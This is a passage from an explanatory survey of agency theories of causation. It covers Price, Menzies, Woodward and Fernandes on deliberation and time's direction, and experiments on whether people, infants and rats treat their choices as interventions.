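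The two views could imply different things about a mismatched agent, but the simulation doesn't settle which is right. Someone who moves a piece in a simulated world and then watches broken cups reassemble would naturally say that she affected what she saw next, even though entropy was falling on the screen, and this fits Price's view. But the computer running the simulation obeys ordinary thermodynamics, so Ismael can say that the influence followed the computer's entropy gradient. A better test would be an agent with no computer between her and the reversed world, but Ismael argues that nature doesn't produce one.

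### A machine that learns by acting

Ismael's claim that agents must run along the gradient draws on a model of a very simple agent. Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, introduced the model, and Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, used it to examine Price's view. The agent has a power source, a sensor, an actuator that acts on the world, and a learning machine. It learns in a cycle:

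1. The actuator does something, and the agent keeps a record of it.
2. The learning machine uses a copy of this record to predict what the sensor will register.
3. The sensor responds to the world, and the agent records the result.
4. The learning machine compares the result with its prediction and adjusts itself to do better next time.

When the predictions are good enough, the learning machine contains a model of how the sensor's readings depend on the actuator's movements. Milburn and Shrapnel identify causal relations with relations between the machine's internal records. An agent whose devices were just a light source and a light detector would learn only about light.

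Every part of this cycle has a thermodynamic direction. The actuator does work on the world and loses free energy (energy available for doing work). The world does work on the sensor, which gains free energy. Resetting the actuator and sensor uses power and releases heat. Learning also releases heat, and it requires some random noise, so a machine with less noise learns more slowly and no physical learner is free of error. Evans and colleagues conclude that such a machine can affect only what comes later and learn only about what came earlier.

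The model supports Ismael's claim that the alignment is physical, but Evans and colleagues think it also supports Price. If different pockets of the universe had opposite gradients, agents in them would disagree about the direction of both time and causation. They consider this disagreement a feature of Price's view rather than a defect.

The model does less to explain why an agent can't use the correlations between its acts and earlier events. Suppose the machine turns on a heater whenever its sensor registers cold. In its records, heating will be correlated with earlier cold readings as reliably as with later warm ones. The learning machine doesn't use the earlier readings because it is built to predict what comes next. One good answer is that the earlier readings are already in memory, so the machine doesn't need to infer them from the heater. But this relies on what the agent already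 knows, not just on the direction in which its parts run. It also doesn't cover earlier events that affected the machine's behaviour without leaving a reading.

### Agents who exchange messages

Price and Ismael mostly discuss one agent at a time. In a commentary that Ismael discusses in her reply, Emily Adlam doubts that the gradient alone guarantees that agents spread across space and time all have the same direction, or even that one agent keeps the same direction throughout her life. Adlam proposes adding the constraint that the output of a process running in one temporal direction can be the input only to processes running in the same direction.

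To see why, suppose that Ana and Ben have opposite directions in time and can send each other messages. Ben's reply reaches Ana before she has written to him. If Ben always returns the message he received, and Ana always writes the opposite of what she has just read, then no message is consistent with both rules. For example, if Ana reads "yes", she writes "no" and Ben returns "no", so she would have to have read "no" instead. Adlam argues that processes can't form such loops because the universe can't contain contradictions.

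Ismael thinks this proves less than Adlam supposes. A contradiction follows only if nothing can interrupt the loop, and in the real world something always could interrupt it, such as a meteor or a banana peel. If people kept trying to set up such loops, they would find a series of strange accidents, not a contradiction. But Ismael accepts Adlam's main conclusion that agents whose processes can feed freely into one another will share a single direction.

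This limits the disagreement that Price describes. Unlike people on two sides of a border, two communities with opposite views of causation couldn't freely exchange messages to compare their views. Adlam's argument explains why agents who interact agree on a direction, but the entropy gradient is still needed to explain why they agree on the one in which entropy increases.

### Holding the records fixed

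The philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer try to derive the direction of causation from statistical mechanics, the theory behind the example of the gas. Fernandes describes how each works out what would happen if someone decided differently. Loewer holds fixed the present large-scale state of the world and changes only the microscopic state of that person's brain. He then uses the laws and the probabilities of statistical mechanics to calculate what would follow. Albert lets the present large-scale state vary but holds fixed the large-scale state in which the universe began.

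In the café example, Loewer's method gives the right result if there are records of the woman's childhood, such as a school photograph in a Berlin archive. The photograph is part of the present large-scale state, so it stays the same whether she orders the doughnut or the croissant. The childhood it records almost certainly stays the same too. Nothing in the present records this afternoon's indigestion in the same way, so the indigestion can vary with her order. This calculation doesn't involve deliberation, or whether she remembers where she grew up.

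The method is less secure for past events that have left no trace. If every record of a person's childhood has disappeared, holding the present fixed no longer guarantees that her childhood stays fixed too, and the calculation has to rely on how her brain state relates to the rest of history. Fernandes objects more generally that by changing only the brain, Loewer rules out correlations between a person's decision and her surroundings, which he needs to justify. Albert relies on what he calls a "fiction of agency", which Fernandes thinks he leaves unanalysed. In her view, both choose rules that give the right causal verdicts without showing why someone making a decision should care about those rules. Albert suggests that the rules are people's normal methods of inference. But people also normally infer past events from present acts, so he would still have to explain why nobody can exploit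 those links.

### Tamsin's umbrella

Fernandes tries to supply the missing connection with deliberation. On her account, A causes B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Deliberation is proper when it meets three conditions:

- Deciding on an option is good evidence that the option will come about.
- The agent's evidence leaves open which option she will decide on.
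- Her evidence leaves open whether she will get the result she is deciding for the sake of.

Fernandes bases these conditions on the purpose of deliberation, which is to settle an open question so that the agent can make further plans. The conditions don't mention causes.

Suppose that Tamsin usually takes her umbrella when she sees rain. Her decision to take it is normally good evidence of rain, but the account doesn't imply that taking it causes rain. If she has seen the rain, her evidence already settles that it is raining, so she can't properly deliberate about taking the umbrella in order to make it rain. If she hasn't seen the rain or learned of it in some other way, her decision has no reliable connection with the weather. Taking the umbrella can still count as a cause of her staying dry, because that link doesn't depend on her already knowing that she will stay dry.

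Fernandes's account differs from Ramsey's proposal, which makes a decision irrelevant to the past only for the person making it. If Tamsin hasn't seen the weather, her umbrella isn't evidence of rain for her housemate Tod either. Fernandes therefore doesn't need agent-relative credences, and she regards causal relations as objective.

Fernandes's explanation of the direction of causation depends on deliberation coming before decision, and she also tries to explain why it does. Tamsin remembers walking through the hall a minute ago, whatever she decides now. She may also be certain that she will leave the flat in two minutes, but only because of her present intentions and habits. People have nothing like memories of the future. Someone who remembers making a decision has nothing left to settle, so people deliberate about decisions they haven't yet made. Fernandes takes the rest from Albert,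 who argues that the Past Hypothesis explains why there are records of the past and none of the future.

The conditions may be too strict, because Hieronymi's prospective parent still has a decision to make even though she is practically certain that she will adopt. Fernandes would have to say that the friend's forecast leaves open whether the parent will adopt, or that the parent's deliberation isn't proper.

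The account also depends on a version of the tickle defence, because it assumes that past events influence decisions through states of mind that give the agent evidence of those events. Fernandes thinks she needs less from this assumption than defenders of EDT do. If the desire to smoke is a sign of a harmful gene, the desire is part of the agent's objective evidence as long as she has access to it, even if she doesn't realize what it indicates. Fernandes sets aside Newcomb's problem because no real predictor is as reliable as the one in the problem, and adds that such a case plausibly would involve backward causation. She says that if a decision is only partly correlated with a past event, it doesn't settle whether the event happened, so it isn't a cause of the event.

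That last reply rules out too much, because smoking doesn't settle whether someone will get cancer either. Fernandes suggests that an account of probabilistic causes could require only that the decision change the probability of the result. The agent's decision would then have to provide no evidence about the past beyond what her state of mind already provides. But if the lesion also weakens self-control, smoking is further evidence of the lesion even for a woman who knows she has the desire to smoke. Fernandes could count this weakness as part of the woman's evidence if the woman has access to it. But the more evidence an agent counts as having, the more likely it is to settle what she will decide, and Fernandes acknowledges that if the standard were too high, no deliberation would be proper.

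## Would there be causes if there were no agents?

The moon caused tides long before anyone could deliberate. An agency theory has to allow for this, even though it explains causes by what agents could achieve. Menzies and Price tried to do so in 1993 by comparing causation with colour. On one familiar account, red things are just those that would look red, under standard conditions, to anyone with normal eyesight. Philosophers call colour a secondary quality because this account explains it by its effect on observers. They usually treat shape and mass as primary qualities, which need no such explanation. Menzies and Price proposed that causation is also a secondary quality, but one that depends on what people do rather than what they see. They argued that four standard objections to the agency theory are no stronger than parallel objections about colour, which philosophers already know how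 to answer.

How much the comparison has to establish depends on what the agency theory is a theory of. It could be a theory of what causation is, on which nothing is a cause except through some relation to agents. It could be a theory of what causal words mean, or of the rules people follow when they use them. Or it could only be a theory of why people have the concept of a cause, which is the version Price now prefers.

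### Evidence and definition

Experiments are an excellent way to find causes. One objection is that agency theorists mistake this fact about evidence for a fact about causation itself. Menzies and Price reply that evidence for a quality can also be part of what the quality is. A tomato's looking red is evidence that it is red, and on the account above, being red just is being disposed to look red.

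The reply shows only that an agency theory could be true. Strandin points out that people's concept of weight developed in connection with lifting things, which gives us no reason to think that an object's mass depends on what anyone can lift. An agency theorist needs a reason to class causation with colour rather than with mass. Strandin finds two possible reasons in Price's work. One is that agents in different circumstances would apply the concept of causation differently. The other is that only an agency theory can distinguish causes from effects and from mere correlates.

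Price now avoids the objection by giving up any attempt to say what causation is. He describes his project as "philosophical anthropology", which explains why creatures in our situation come to speak and think in causal terms. Strandin doubts that Price can avoid metaphysics this way. In 1992 Price wrote that the difference between cause and effect is, in a certain sense, "not in the world" but a product of our perspective. Anyone who thinks that causation has an objective direction must reject this, even if Price calls his project anthropology. Tracing the concept of causation to people's experience of acting wouldn't by itself contradict any view of causation. But Price also thinks that the concept's origin affects what it applies to, and that claim goes beyond anthropology.

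### Learning what it is to bring something about

The 1993 definition explains causing in terms of "bringing about", which seems to be just another name for causing. Defining "red" as "looks red" has a similar problem. A child who doesn't know what "red" means can't learn it from that definition, but she can learn it if someone shows her a tomato, a postbox and a fire engine. Menzies and Price think people can also learn what "bringing about" means from examples, because a teacher could point to a child's own successes without using any causal words.

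Woodward objected that this gives experience too large a role. He thinks people need built-in neural mechanisms as well as learning to acquire the concept of a cause, and that much of the learning is acquiring practical skills, which the brain seems to store separately from memories of particular events. Price replies that Woodward has misunderstood the word "experience", though he admits the 1993 paper encouraged the mistake. Menzies and Price meant experience of acting in the practical sense used by a school that advertises for someone with teaching experience, and wants a person who has taught rather than one who has watched lessons.

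This answers Woodward, but learning from examples has another problem. Menzies and Price describe the examples as cases in which a person acts, wants a later event, and believes that her act makes that event more probable. A child who claps every evening just before the street lamps come on may meet all these conditions, though her clapping has no effect on the lamps. She could discover her mistake by clapping at noon, but only because her clapping would then vary independently of the time of day. So she needs some grasp of this independence, at least in practice, before her own actions can teach her the difference between causing an event and merely acting before it.

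Strandin raises a related difficulty about the "free act" in the definition of agent probability. Strandin thinks the act's lack of an earlier history helps only because it implies that nothing outside the agent caused the act. But then it doesn't matter that an agent was involved. If a device pushed the barometer needle down whenever a particular radioactive atom decayed, the needle would be as useless for predicting storms as when a person sets it by tossing a coin.

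Hausman (1997), in *Causation, Agency, and Independence*, argues that agency theories are part of a more general theory, based on independence, that avoids their difficulties. On a view like this, free acts and radioactive decays are both good tests for causes because they are often independent of the other influences at work. This undermines the second of Strandin's two candidates, the idea that only an agency theory can separate causes from correlates. It doesn't show that people would have become interested in the distinction if they had never acted.

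Price concedes that circularity would be fatal to an agency theory about what a world must contain for there to be causes in it. Such a theory would explain causation in terms of agency, which is itself a kind of causation. Price thinks that the 1993 paper instead analysed the concept of causation, and that its appeal to examples is an adequate defence against the charge of circularity. But he would now rather give up the analysis too.

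His alternative begins with two early humans, Alice and Bob. Alice points at a tomato and grunts "red", and Bob picks up the habit. An anthropologist may explain this by saying that they are both "seeing red", but Alice and Bob don't need any words for what goes on inside them. Similarly, the first people to use causal concepts had to be agents, but they didn't have to think of themselves as agents. The anthropologist can use causal terms to describe what these people did without assuming that they already had those terms.

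This removes the circle, but it doesn't build causation out of agency. The anthropologist assumes that early humans' acts had effects, and so treats causation as something that already existed for them to exploit. Price accepts that agency is, in Woodward's phrase, "one variety of causal transaction among others". Circularity is therefore a serious objection to an agency theory of what causation is, and it still threatens the 1993 analysis of what causal words mean, but it is no objection to an explanation of why people have the concept.

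Woodward's theory is also circular, because he defines an intervention in causal terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such a theory can still be informative, since it can conflict with other theories. For example, if a gardener doesn't water a plant and it dies, an interventionist counts his failure as a cause, because changing whether he waters the plant would change whether it dies. Some philosophers disagree, because they hold that a cause must transfer energy, or something similar, to its effect. Strandin still thinks Woodward's account is too circular to define causation, but recommends keeping part of it as a guide to what people can infer from experiments. Strandin's criticism also applies to agency theorists. If they rely on free acts alone, they count the inert pill as a cause of recovery, but adding conditions to exclude such cases makes their definition circular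 again.

### Earthquakes and the early universe

The earth's movement around the sun helps to cause the seasons, and friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989. Nobody can stop the earth or hold the plates still. An agency theorist might say that a sufficiently powerful agent could, but Menzies and Price rejected this because testing something can change it. One of their examples is rhodopsin, a light-sensitive pigment in the eye. They think it plausible that rhodopsin is yellow, although light changes its chemistry and makes it look red. Similarly, an agent strong enough to grip a continental plate might disturb the rock so much that she learned nothing about ordinary earthquakes.

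Menzies and Price therefore weakened the account of colour. An object is red if it would look red to a normal observer under standard conditions, or if its intrinsic properties (the ones it has in itself) closely resemble those of an object that would. Similarly, one event causes another if an agent could use the first as a means to the second, or if the intrinsic features of the events' situation closely resemble those of a situation where an agent could do so. Seismologists can make the plates move in an artificial model, and Menzies and Price think real plates resemble the model closely enough.

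Woodward asks what makes the resemblance close enough. Suppose someone builds a model of a fault from the same rock at one-thousandth scale. It has a billionth of the weight but rests on a millionth of the area, so the rock at the bottom is under a thousandth of the pressure. Rock that snaps under light pressure can bend and flow under heavy pressure, so the model may behave differently from the fault even though it has the same shape and material. To choose a better model, a seismologist has to know that pressure matters. Woodward concludes that a model resembles the fault in the right way only if the same causal processes operate in both, and this makes the definition circular again.

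The seismologist could learn that pressure matters by squeezing rock samples in a laboratory. This may be how people extend their causal beliefs to things they can't move. But the definition must also specify, without using causal terms, which resemblances count when nobody has done the relevant experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about the gravitational attraction between galaxies. If this attraction resembles the fall of an apple because both obey the same law of gravity, the resemblance has nothing to do with anyone's experience of acting.

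Hausman and Woodward both suspect that the weakened definition makes agents unnecessary. Strandin reports that Hausman thinks agency then matters only to how people acquire causal concepts and discover causes, because the intrinsic features determine what causes what. Woodward offers Menzies and Price two options. They could show that these features reduce to experiences of agency and non-causal resemblances, which they haven't done, or accept that the features exist independently of agents, who merely exploit them. Woodward himself holds the second view.

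A colour theorist faces the same challenge, since someone could say that rhodopsin's colour just is its chemistry. She can answer that yellow things differ greatly in their chemistry and have only their look in common. An agency theorist might similarly say that pulling a lever, bribing an official and spreading a virus have little in common intrinsically, but that each gives an agent a way to make something else happen. This is a better argument for agency than the appeal to resemblance, but it doesn't rule out Woodward's answer that, in each case, changing one thing by an intervention would change another.

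Price replies that if there is a problem here, Woodward has it too. Woodward also believes there are causes inside the sun, in distant galaxies and in the remote past. If he relies on non-causal similarities between those places and our own, he admits that such similarities exist. If he relies on other principles, such as the principle that moving an experiment elsewhere doesn't change its result, Menzies and Price can use them as well.

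In Strandin's view, this confuses the evidence for a causal claim with what the claim means. Woodward may need such principles to learn about the inside of the sun, but he doesn't need them in his theory, because he thinks an intervention on every cause is possible in some sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests an intervention is possible in this sense if a well-supported theory describes it coherently and determines what would follow, even if the laws of physics rule it out. The very early universe was too hot for even atoms to exist, but a cosmologist may still be able to calculate what would have happened if some region had been denser, without imagining an agent who could survive there.

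Price uses another example to argue that even these calculations may depend on our standpoint. He imagines a distant region that we can reach only through two wormholes, which are shortcuts through space and time. If we sent matching clocks through different wormholes, they would arrive running in opposite directions in time. Whether we could use one event there as a means to another would then depend on which wormhole we used. Price concludes that when people extend the concept of a cause to places they can't reach, the extension is provisional, and they may have to revise it as they learn more physics.

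The example makes it hard to say which of two events is the cause, but not whether they are connected. People using either wormhole could agree that the friction and the earthquake aren't merely correlated. The example therefore works against Woodward only if the direction of causation depends on the agent's own direction in time, as Price holds. As Price admits, defenders of the 1993 theory also can't use the example, because that theory recognized only one way for agents to see causal relations.

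### Stones that someone has already thrown

Past events, like earthquakes, are beyond anyone's control. Siriwardena uses them to argue against a version of the theory, suggested by Price's later work, that describes the unstated rules people follow when they call something a cause. The obvious rule is that a person will agree that A causes B if her own credences pass the agent-probability test. But suppose she has just watched Suzy, alone this time, break a bottle with a stone. She will say that the throw broke the bottle, although the throw is over and she can't think of it as something she might now do.

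She could imagine herself back at the moment before the throw, with the throw as one of her options. That works when Suzy throws alone. When Billy throws too, the rule fails because the bottle was going to break anyway, and Siriwardena shows that looking into the future doesn't help. Suppose two robots are programmed to throw at the same moment, one harder than the other. An onlooker can say in advance that the harder throw will break the bottle, while knowing that the bottle will break with or without it.

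An agency theorist might add a step to the chain. Suzy's throw made her stone hit the bottle, and the impact broke the glass, whereas Billy's stone never touched it. Even if the theorist can turn this into a general rule, there is still the problem that some causes make their effects less likely. In an example that Siriwardena adapts, a squirrel kicks away a golf ball that is rolling towards the hole, but the ball happens to curve back down the slope and drop in. The kick was a cause of the hole-in-one, but someone who wanted a hole-in-one would not choose it as a means. Suppose the ball had a 20 per cent chance of going in, and a kicked ball has a 1 per cent chance. By the agent-probability test, kicking the ball is a way to prevent a hole-in-one.

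The theorist could describe the kick more precisely. Given its exact force and angle and the slope of the green, the ball may have been almost certain to go in. Siriwardena objects that the theorist has no general way to choose the right description without already knowing what caused what.

Such cases have long been a problem for theories of what causation is, and Siriwardena shows that they are also a problem for a theory of how people talk about it. Price therefore can't avoid the problem just by turning from causes to causal language. But people might still have formed the concept of causation through acting and later learned to apply it to particular events by other rules. Siriwardena allows for this looser connection and suggests that Woodward's interventions could help describe the rules.

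### A world without agents

A crude agency theory would imply that lightning couldn't start fires in a world without agents. Menzies and Price reject this implication by comparing lightning with ancient sunsets, which were red before anything had eyes. We apply the word "red" by the standards of our own eyesight, even to times when nobody was there to see. If we had evolved with different eyes, we might have had different colour concepts, but by our actual standards the sunsets would still have been red. Likewise, by our actual standards, lightning would have caused fires even if there had never been any agents.

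David Lewis had argued, in discussing a similar theory of values, that this move makes the worry harder to state but doesn't remove it. People with different eyes would have applied their own standards to the same sunsets, and would have been as entitled to do so as we are to apply ours. Menzies and Price accepted this but claimed that causation is more objective than colour, because analogies let agents with different powers agree about causes. An agent who could move continental plates would see for herself the link between friction and earthquakes that we accept by analogy. A weaker agent could use analogies to recognize causes that we can control but she can't.

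Strandin takes Menzies and Price to accept that a world of mere observers, like Dummett's intelligent trees, would contain no causation. Price's comparison with foreigners suggests the weaker claim that creatures that had never acted would have no use for the concept of a cause, just as people who had never lived in tribes would have no use for the concept of a foreigner. But we do have the concept of a cause, and we can apply it to the trees' world as well as our own.

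Woodward thinks it would be "bizarre and magical" to suppose that our ability to use one thing as a means to another creates the connection between them. Price doesn't suppose this. He and Woodward disagree about the status of the standards people apply. Price thinks these standards vary with an agent's direction in time and the possibilities she takes seriously.

Strandin replies to Price's example of the patient who lacked antibiotics with a case about a failed harvest. People blame a lack of rain, not the failure of hydrogen and oxygen in the air to combine into water, although either source of water could have saved the crops. Someone who considered the second source a serious possibility would disagree with us about how likely it was, but not necessarily about what water does for crops. Many kinds of theories of causation allow for such differences, so the differences aren't evidence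 for an agency theory in particular.

Woodward also asks why people and other animals would have evolved to distinguish causes from correlations if the world contained only correlations. Price answers by comparing causal concepts with words such as "here" and "now". A hiker can't use even a perfect map without knowing which point on it is *here*, and the map doesn't show this because it doesn't represent anyone's point of view. Price thinks causal concepts are useful to agents in a similar way.

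The comparison explains how a concept can be useful even if it depends on where its user stands, but it doesn't make causation any less objective than Woodward says. The hiker is right or wrong about where she is because she really is at some point on the map. If causal beliefs are similar, something in the world has to make them right or wrong. Price could say that they are right or wrong depending on whether a correlation persists when an agent acts. Woodward can reply that experiments discover whether it persists, and that this is the independent relation he has been talking about. He asks what an experiment to rule out a common cause would be investigating if the difference between causes and correlations came only from people's attitudes.

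Price thinks Woodward's best point about objectivity comes from comparing three kinds of agent. The first knows only that its own acts have regular results. The second also understands that the same acts have the same results when others perform them. The third understands that the same relation can hold in nature when nobody acts. People are agents of the third kind, so an agency theory has to explain how they get from knowing the results of their own acts to recognising causes that involve no one. Price concedes that a full defence of the 1993 paper would have to compare this step with the way people come to treat colours as belonging to objects.

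He doesn't concede that the step takes people beyond every human standpoint. He thinks different agents could take it and still disagree about which way causes run, which would make interventions less of a natural kind than Woodward supposes. But even if he is right, much of what people learn by acting doesn't depend on agents. In a world without agents, a falling rock could knock down something shaped like a barometer needle, and storms would be no more common afterwards. Creatures that only watched the weather could notice this, though they might never have a reason to care about the difference between a needle that falls with the pressure and one that a rock knocks down.

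## Do people, animals and machines treat choices as interventions?

Price's claim that people have causal concepts because they are agents is partly a claim about psychology, so experiments can test some of it. They can show whether people who are choosing treat their own acts as interventions, and whether acting helps a learner find out what causes what. It is harder to test whether a creature that had never acted, like Dummett's intelligent trees, could acquire causal concepts, because people and animals act from birth. Machines are useful for testing this because a programmer can train one entirely on records of what others did.

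### Raised by nature or raised by a doctor

In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) tested whether people who have learned about a system only by observing it still distinguish between observing an event and producing it by an intervention. In the first of four experiments, 50 students at the University of Göttingen read about substances in the blood of chimpanzees. Half read that a substance called pixin raises both histamine and sonin, and that histamine has no effect on sonin. The other half read that histamine also raises sonin, through a chain of other substances.

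All the students then studied the same records of 20 chimpanzees. Ten had raised levels of everything, and the other ten had normal levels. The students then imagined 20 new animals and estimated how many would have raised sonin. In some questions, a doctor had only measured the animals' histamine. In others, the doctor had injected them with something that raised or lowered it. The table gives the average estimates, with the correct answers in brackets.

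| | Histamine doesn't affect sonin | Histamine raises sonin |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor finds raised histamine | 17.4 (20) | 17.4 (20) |
| Doctor raises histamine | 8.5 (10) | 17.7 (20) |
| Doctor finds normal histamine | 3.0 (0) | 2.3 (0) |
| Doctor lowers histamine | 4.8 (10) | 3.6 (10) |

In the left-hand column, the correct answer to the second question is 10, because the injection is no evidence about pixin, which half of the animals have anyway. The students couldn't have copied this answer from the records, since no animal in them had raised histamine and normal sonin. Someone who relied on the correlation would have said 20.

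The students did much worse when the doctor lowered histamine. Some thought this might push sonin below normal too. Answers also varied widely. The mean of 8.5 had a standard deviation of 6.6, so many students were far from 10, and Waldmann and Hagmayer suspect that some answered questions about interventions as if they were about observations.

In a later experiment, 32 students learned about a bacterium that gives dogs both stomach trouble and antibodies. When 16 of the 20 dogs in the records were infected, the students expected 13.3 of 20 new dogs to have antibodies after somebody gave them stomach trouble. When only 4 were infected, they expected 8.3. The correct answers were 15 and 5, so the students used the records as well as the causal diagram, but adjusted too little.

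People can therefore work out the result of an intervention that they have neither performed nor seen. An agency theorist can accept this, provided she doesn't claim that people must learn each causal connection by trying it out. But the students were given diagrams with the causal arrows already drawn, so the experiments show how people use causal beliefs but not how they acquire them. And the person intervening was an imaginary doctor, whereas the dispute about deliberation concerns a person's own choices.

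### Housework and cold water

Hagmayer and Sloman studied choices in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009). In one of their scenarios, 82 of every 100 men who help with the housework are in good health, compared with 32 of every 100 who don't. A friend who wants to be healthier asks whether he should start helping. Some participants read that housework is good exercise. Others read that men who care about equality also tend to care about their health, so they do housework and eat better. Both groups saw the same statistics, but participants were much more willing to recommend housework if they had read that it was good exercise.

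In two further experiments, participants drew similar conclusions from a choice and from an intervention. These results support the claim that people reason as CDT recommends when they make choices, at least when someone has explained the causes to them. The results support the agency theory less, because the participants used a causal explanation to decide whether the housework was a useful means. Price also needs people to be able to reason the other way, from what is useful as a means to what is a cause.

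People don't always treat their choices as interventions. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in very cold water, exercise, and then hold it in the water again. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that such people tolerate it worse. The students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told went with a long life, although how long someone keeps an arm in cold water doesn't affect how long they live.

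This looks like EDT in practice, with people acting to get good news. But most of the students denied that they had tried to change their time, and the few who admitted it were less likely to conclude that they were healthy. It seems the students could take comfort from the result only if they didn't think they had chosen it. If so, they accepted that a deliberate act is poor evidence about its usual causes, but avoided applying this to themselves.

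Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested a similar explanation. Participants learned that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence, then had to follow dots on a screen as fast as they could. They changed their speed in the flattering direction only when the feedback on their performance was vague. Precise figures presumably made it harder to overlook what they were doing. This fits Huttegger's view that an act stops being evidence about the agent as she becomes clearer about her own motives, but also shows that ordinary people often aren't clear about them.

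Quattrone and Tversky's other study is harder to explain as self-deception. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about an imaginary election. Under the first, the result depended on how many of each party's supporters turned out, so a student's decision to vote was a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Under the second, the result depended on voters who belonged to neither party, and the student's decision was no sign of what they would do. A single vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but students who read the first were more likely to say they would vote.

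Quattrone and Tversky call this an illusion. Ahmed would disagree, because the students are in much the same position as his Alice and Bob, who reason alike. The study shows that people sometimes treat their own choices as evidence, even when the task isn't vague. This counts against the view that deliberating automatically makes a choice look like an intervention.

### Learning by acting

When people have to discover a causal structure, intervening usually helps. In Lagnado and Sloman's *Learning Causal Structure*, participants tried to identify a chain in which one event causes a second and the second causes a third. Those who only observed the events tended to treat the first two as separate causes and systematically picked the wrong structure. Those who could intervene did better. Other experiments that Waldmann and Hagmayer review had similar results, although the people who intervened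 were still far from perfect.

This advantage has at least two explanations. An intervention can provide information that watching would not, as in the example of the runner's training and fitness. But someone who intervenes also chooses what to look at, knows when the change happened and sees what follows it. A spectator might do just as well if somebody pointed these things out. *Seeing is as good as doing* compared people who learned to control a complicated changing system by operating it with people who learned by watching, and concluded that watching can be enough.

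Adults already have years of experience of acting, so infants are a better test of where causal ideas come from. The psychologist Albert Michotte thought that people see some causal relations directly. When one ball rolls into another and the second moves off, viewers see the first ball launch the second, whether or not they can move the balls themselves. If Michotte is right, at least one source of causal ideas doesn't depend on deliberation.

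At a little over six months, babies usually begin to distinguish such launches from similar sequences with a gap or a delay. David Rakison and Lauren Krogh, in *Does causal action facilitate causal perception in infants younger than 6 months of age?* (2012), gave some babies of four and a half months Velcro-covered mittens that let them pick up balls they were too clumsy to grasp. Other babies wore mittens that didn't stick. Afterwards, only the babies who had managed to move the balls responded to launches as causal. Both groups had waved their arms at the balls, so success in moving them seems to have made the difference, as Menzies and Price would expect. But a few minutes of picking things up could also have taught the babies how balls behave, or made them pay closer attention.

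In *Just do it?* (2010), Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues showed toddlers of about two a block that slid by itself and touched a base, after which a toy aeroplane connected to the base lit up. The toddlers learned to look towards the aeroplane when the block reached the base. But when they were free to move the block, they didn't push it to the base to make the aeroplane light up, whereas four-year-olds did. Toddlers also succeeded if they had seen a person move the block, if the objects touched directly, or if the experimenter described the events in causal language.

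So the toddlers could predict one event from another without seeing the first as a means to the second. In Woodward's terms, they seem to have been between understanding the effects of other people's acts and understanding causes that don't involve people. This order of development fits the agency theory, which holds that people begin with acts and extend the idea to nature. But contact between objects helped the toddlers even when nobody had moved anything, which fits Michotte's view.

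According to the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, research on children's causal learning has stressed agency, mechanism, association or probabilistic models. On the probabilistic approach, which she examines most closely, causal beliefs serve to support conclusions about possibilities, including possible interventions. A child could learn from her own acts, other people's acts and patterns she has noticed, without any of these being the original source of the concept of causation. This seems to fit the evidence best. Preschool children can also learn which things are causes by watching someone else try them. Experimenters can't find out what a child would fail to learn if she never acted, because they can't raise a child that way.

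### Rats at the lever

If causal ideas come from acting, animals that can't speak may have some of them too. Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, argued that rats pass a version of the test for seeing and doing. Rats learned that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by sugar water. On the researchers' interpretation, the rats came to regard the light as a common cause of both. The researchers then added a new lever to the cage. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in the next cage that heard the tone at the same moments, regardless of what the partner was doing.

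A rat that only hears the tone should infer that the light has probably occurred, and so expect sugar water, but a rat that produced the tone itself should not expect any, because its own action explains the tone. Bowers and Timberlake, who offer a rival explanation based on a later experiment, compare this with ringing your own doorbell, which gives you no reason to think you have a visitor. As predicted, the rats that had produced the tone put their noses into the feeder less often than their partners, which had only heard it.

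The researchers started with 32 rats. According to *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats*, they excluded five that hadn't learned to expect food after the light and lost data from four more because of faulty equipment, leaving 23. The same rats had learned that a different sound came at the same time as the sugar water, and producing that sound with the lever didn't make them visit the feeder less. The difference between the rats' responses to the two sounds barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

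A second experiment, with 40 rats, added a group trained on a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before the food. These rats should expect food even after producing the tone themselves. But while the tone was sounding, their expectation of food did not differ significantly from that of the common-cause group. The predicted difference appeared only between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended. Food would arrive then in the chain, but Blaisdell and colleagues say that rats with the common-cause training should have expected it at the same time as the tone, which makes the result less clear.

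Dominic Dwyer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the rats visited the feeder less because they were busy with the lever. Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They pointed out that rats visited the feeder often after using the lever to produce the other sound, and that rats in the two tone conditions pressed the lever about equally often, averaging 21 and 19 presses. But Dwyer's group reported that the effect also appeared after kinds of training that shouldn't produce it on the causal account.

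Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, repeated the basic experiment with 20 rats and recorded their behaviour in two-second periods, including those before each press. The rats that produced the tone visited the feeder less than their partners while it sounded, but more in the ten seconds before it. Neither a causal inference from the tone nor competition with the lever explains the earlier difference, because the tone hadn't yet sounded and the rats hadn't yet pressed the lever.

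Their explanation is that hungry rats search for food in a regular sequence. They explore, then poke their noses into crevices, then grab and bite anything about the size of prey, such as a lever. A rat that has just seized the lever is at the end of this sequence, so it is temporarily less inclined to poke its nose into the feeder. The best evidence is that the partner rats, whose levers did nothing, also visited the feeder more before touching the lever and less just afterwards, although they hadn't produced a tone that they could explain away.

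Bowers and Timberlake also doubt that the original prediction follows from the causal model. In the test, the rats could see that the light was off. If the light causes the food, a rat that knows there was no light shouldn't expect food after the tone, whoever produced it. In their second experiment, Blaisdell's team removed the light bulb from the cages, which may have made the absence of light less obvious, but the prediction would then follow only if the rats treated the missing light as an unknown.

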